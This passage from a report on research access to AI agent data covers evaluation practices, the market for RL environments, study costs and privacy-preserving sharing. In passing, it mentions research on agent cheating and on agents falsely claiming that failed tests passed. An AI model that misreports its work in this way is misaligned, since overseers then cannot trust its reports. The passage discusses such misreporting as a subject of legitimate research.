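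Only 31 people answered the survey's question about how they check an agent's work. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people and 16 (52%) used a model as a judge. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates for the industry.

The interviews give reasons for the lack of benchmarks. Two teams in regulated fields, one of which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, couldn't find public data and spent months having experts create and label their own. Another team adapts its agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so one standard test wouldn't fit. Results can also come too late to be useful. For example, an AI agent's mistake on an insurance task may not show until a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

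In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent also took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The study ended in November 2025, and companies may give newer agents more freedom. But if many workplaces still use agents this way, recordings of the agents' work would contain few of the long, unsupervised tasks that researchers want.

### The market for task environments

AI developers pay other companies to build environments and tasks, mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that a verifier accepts. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. That amount, if spent, would be more than forty times the $25 million that Open Philanthropy gave to its agent benchmark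 program.

Much of this work is ordinary programming. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that environments for computer use require copies of existing websites, which are slow to build, so developers have outsourced much of the work. It puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, historically one of the largest contractors, above $1.4 billion, but that includes sales of other kinds of training data. Investors are still funding new suppliers. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, lists employees or other insiders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among one startup's backers.

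These sums show the size of the market but not the price of a task. Surge AI's catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, lists ready-made datasets for coding, command-line and office work but gives no prices. Selected AI developers can train on a full dataset and pay only if their model improves. These terms are of little use to a university group that wants to test models rather than train them. Suppliers also have a reason to keep their tasks out of public datasets, since customers are unlikely to pay for what they can download.

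### What one study costs to run

Running agents on existing tasks is much cheaper than building new ones. A study that runs three models five times each on 138 tasks would need 2,070 runs, or 2.07 billion tokens at a million tokens per run.

The bill depends heavily on caching. An agent sends the model its whole history at every step, so most of the input repeats what it sent before. Providers usually charge much less for repeated input they still have in memory. In the Copilot records, about 93% of all tokens were repeated input, 6% were new input and 0.7% were output. The table applies these shares to a hypothetical model that costs $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for repeated input and $25 for output. Actual prices vary, and the bill changes in proportion.

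| Study | Tokens | Cost at the example prices |
|---|---|---|
| 138 tasks of a million tokens | 2.07 billion | About $2,000 |
| The same, if hidden reasoning raises output to 5% of tokens | 2.07 billion | About $4,100 |
| The same as the first, without the discount for repeated input | 2.07 billion | About $10,600 |
| 32 scenarios of a million tokens | 480 million | About $460 |

The second row matters because the Copilot records don't count reasoning tokens, which providers normally bill as output. The last row is closer to a real replication of AgencyBench, which averages a million tokens per scenario, not per task. None of the rows includes judge models, simulated users, virtual machines or failed trials.

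Published costs are of the same order of magnitude. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions, reports a total cost of about $3,700 for its experiments. A set of 2,070 runs would cost about $2,300 at the price per run that Roth and colleagues paid for their cheating tests. Fifteen full runs of SWE-Milestone, five for each of three models, would cost about $7,500 at a leading model's price.

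Many university groups could pay such amounts from an ordinary grant, but they would struggle more to fund studies of rare behavior. Distinguishing a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs from one that misbehaves twice takes about 47,000 runs in total. Those runs would cost about $45,000 at the example prices, or about $235,000 at SWE-Milestone's price of roughly $5 per goal. Building tasks is expensive too. The 300 tasks in OS-Blind took experts more than 1,000 hours, which comes to more than $50,000 at $50 an hour.

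Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. That would help researchers who can study the level of ability models had last year, but those who need the newest models still have to pay the current price.

Some programs cover part of these costs. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside researchers free credit for using their models, and a US government pilot, the National AI Research Resource, has given academics computing time. This support helps researchers run agents on public tasks, but it doesn't give them access to companies' logs.

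### Reasons for secrecy and possible answers

Companies most often cite privacy as their reason for withholding data, and researchers have tried several ways of sharing it without exposing users. The simplest is to publish only statistics, but these rarely show how an agent behaved. *UserSWE* (2026) releases more detailed statistics from 20,859 private sessions with a commercial coding assistant, giving the probabilities of what a user does next based on how the session began. Other researchers can use these to make simulated users behave more like real ones, without seeing anyone's messages.

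Another option is to remove part of the text. *TokTier* (2026) describes a public set of recorded agent runs in which filler of the same length replaces everything the agent wrote, while many commands and program outputs remain. The set is unsuitable for studying honesty because a reader might see that a test failed, but not whether the agent then claimed it had passed.

Researchers can also ask a company's users for their chats directly. In the user study for *SWE-WhatIf*, participants read their own chats and choose which to donate. Sensitive details are deleted before the upload, and the researchers delete the chats after building tests from them. Participants are paid and see how three agents handle a moment from their own work. Some private text can remain, such as the user's first message. The method also works best for people who own what they share.

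Contamination is a stronger reason to withhold tasks than to withhold logs. A company could keep its tasks private and run outsiders' agents on them, as makers of held-out sets can. It could also run an outside researcher's judge on its private session logs and return only the rates, though outsiders would have to trust that the company had chosen the sessions fairly.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the details that interest researchers may also help competitors. Liu and colleagues explain that data from Microsoft's servers could reveal confidential information about its models and how it runs them. Releasing logs after a delay might reduce this problem. WildChat was two to three years old when Sheahan and Carroll used it, and it still gave informative estimates for ordinary chat. Agent logs may become outdated sooner, since the tools and the work that people give agents are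 changing quickly.

Some academics get access to a company's private data by working there. Banruo Liu, the lead researcher of the Copilot study, is at the University of Illinois and did the work as a Microsoft intern. Researchers without that access can't check the results against the same data.

Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies test open datasets, made with users' consent, against their private records. A company would publish how far estimates from the public data were from its own rates, without any private conversation leaving its servers. Researchers elsewhere would then know which questions they could answer with public data. OpenAI has done this for chat. For agents, a company would first need to choose a public collection and decide how to imitate the tools the agents use.
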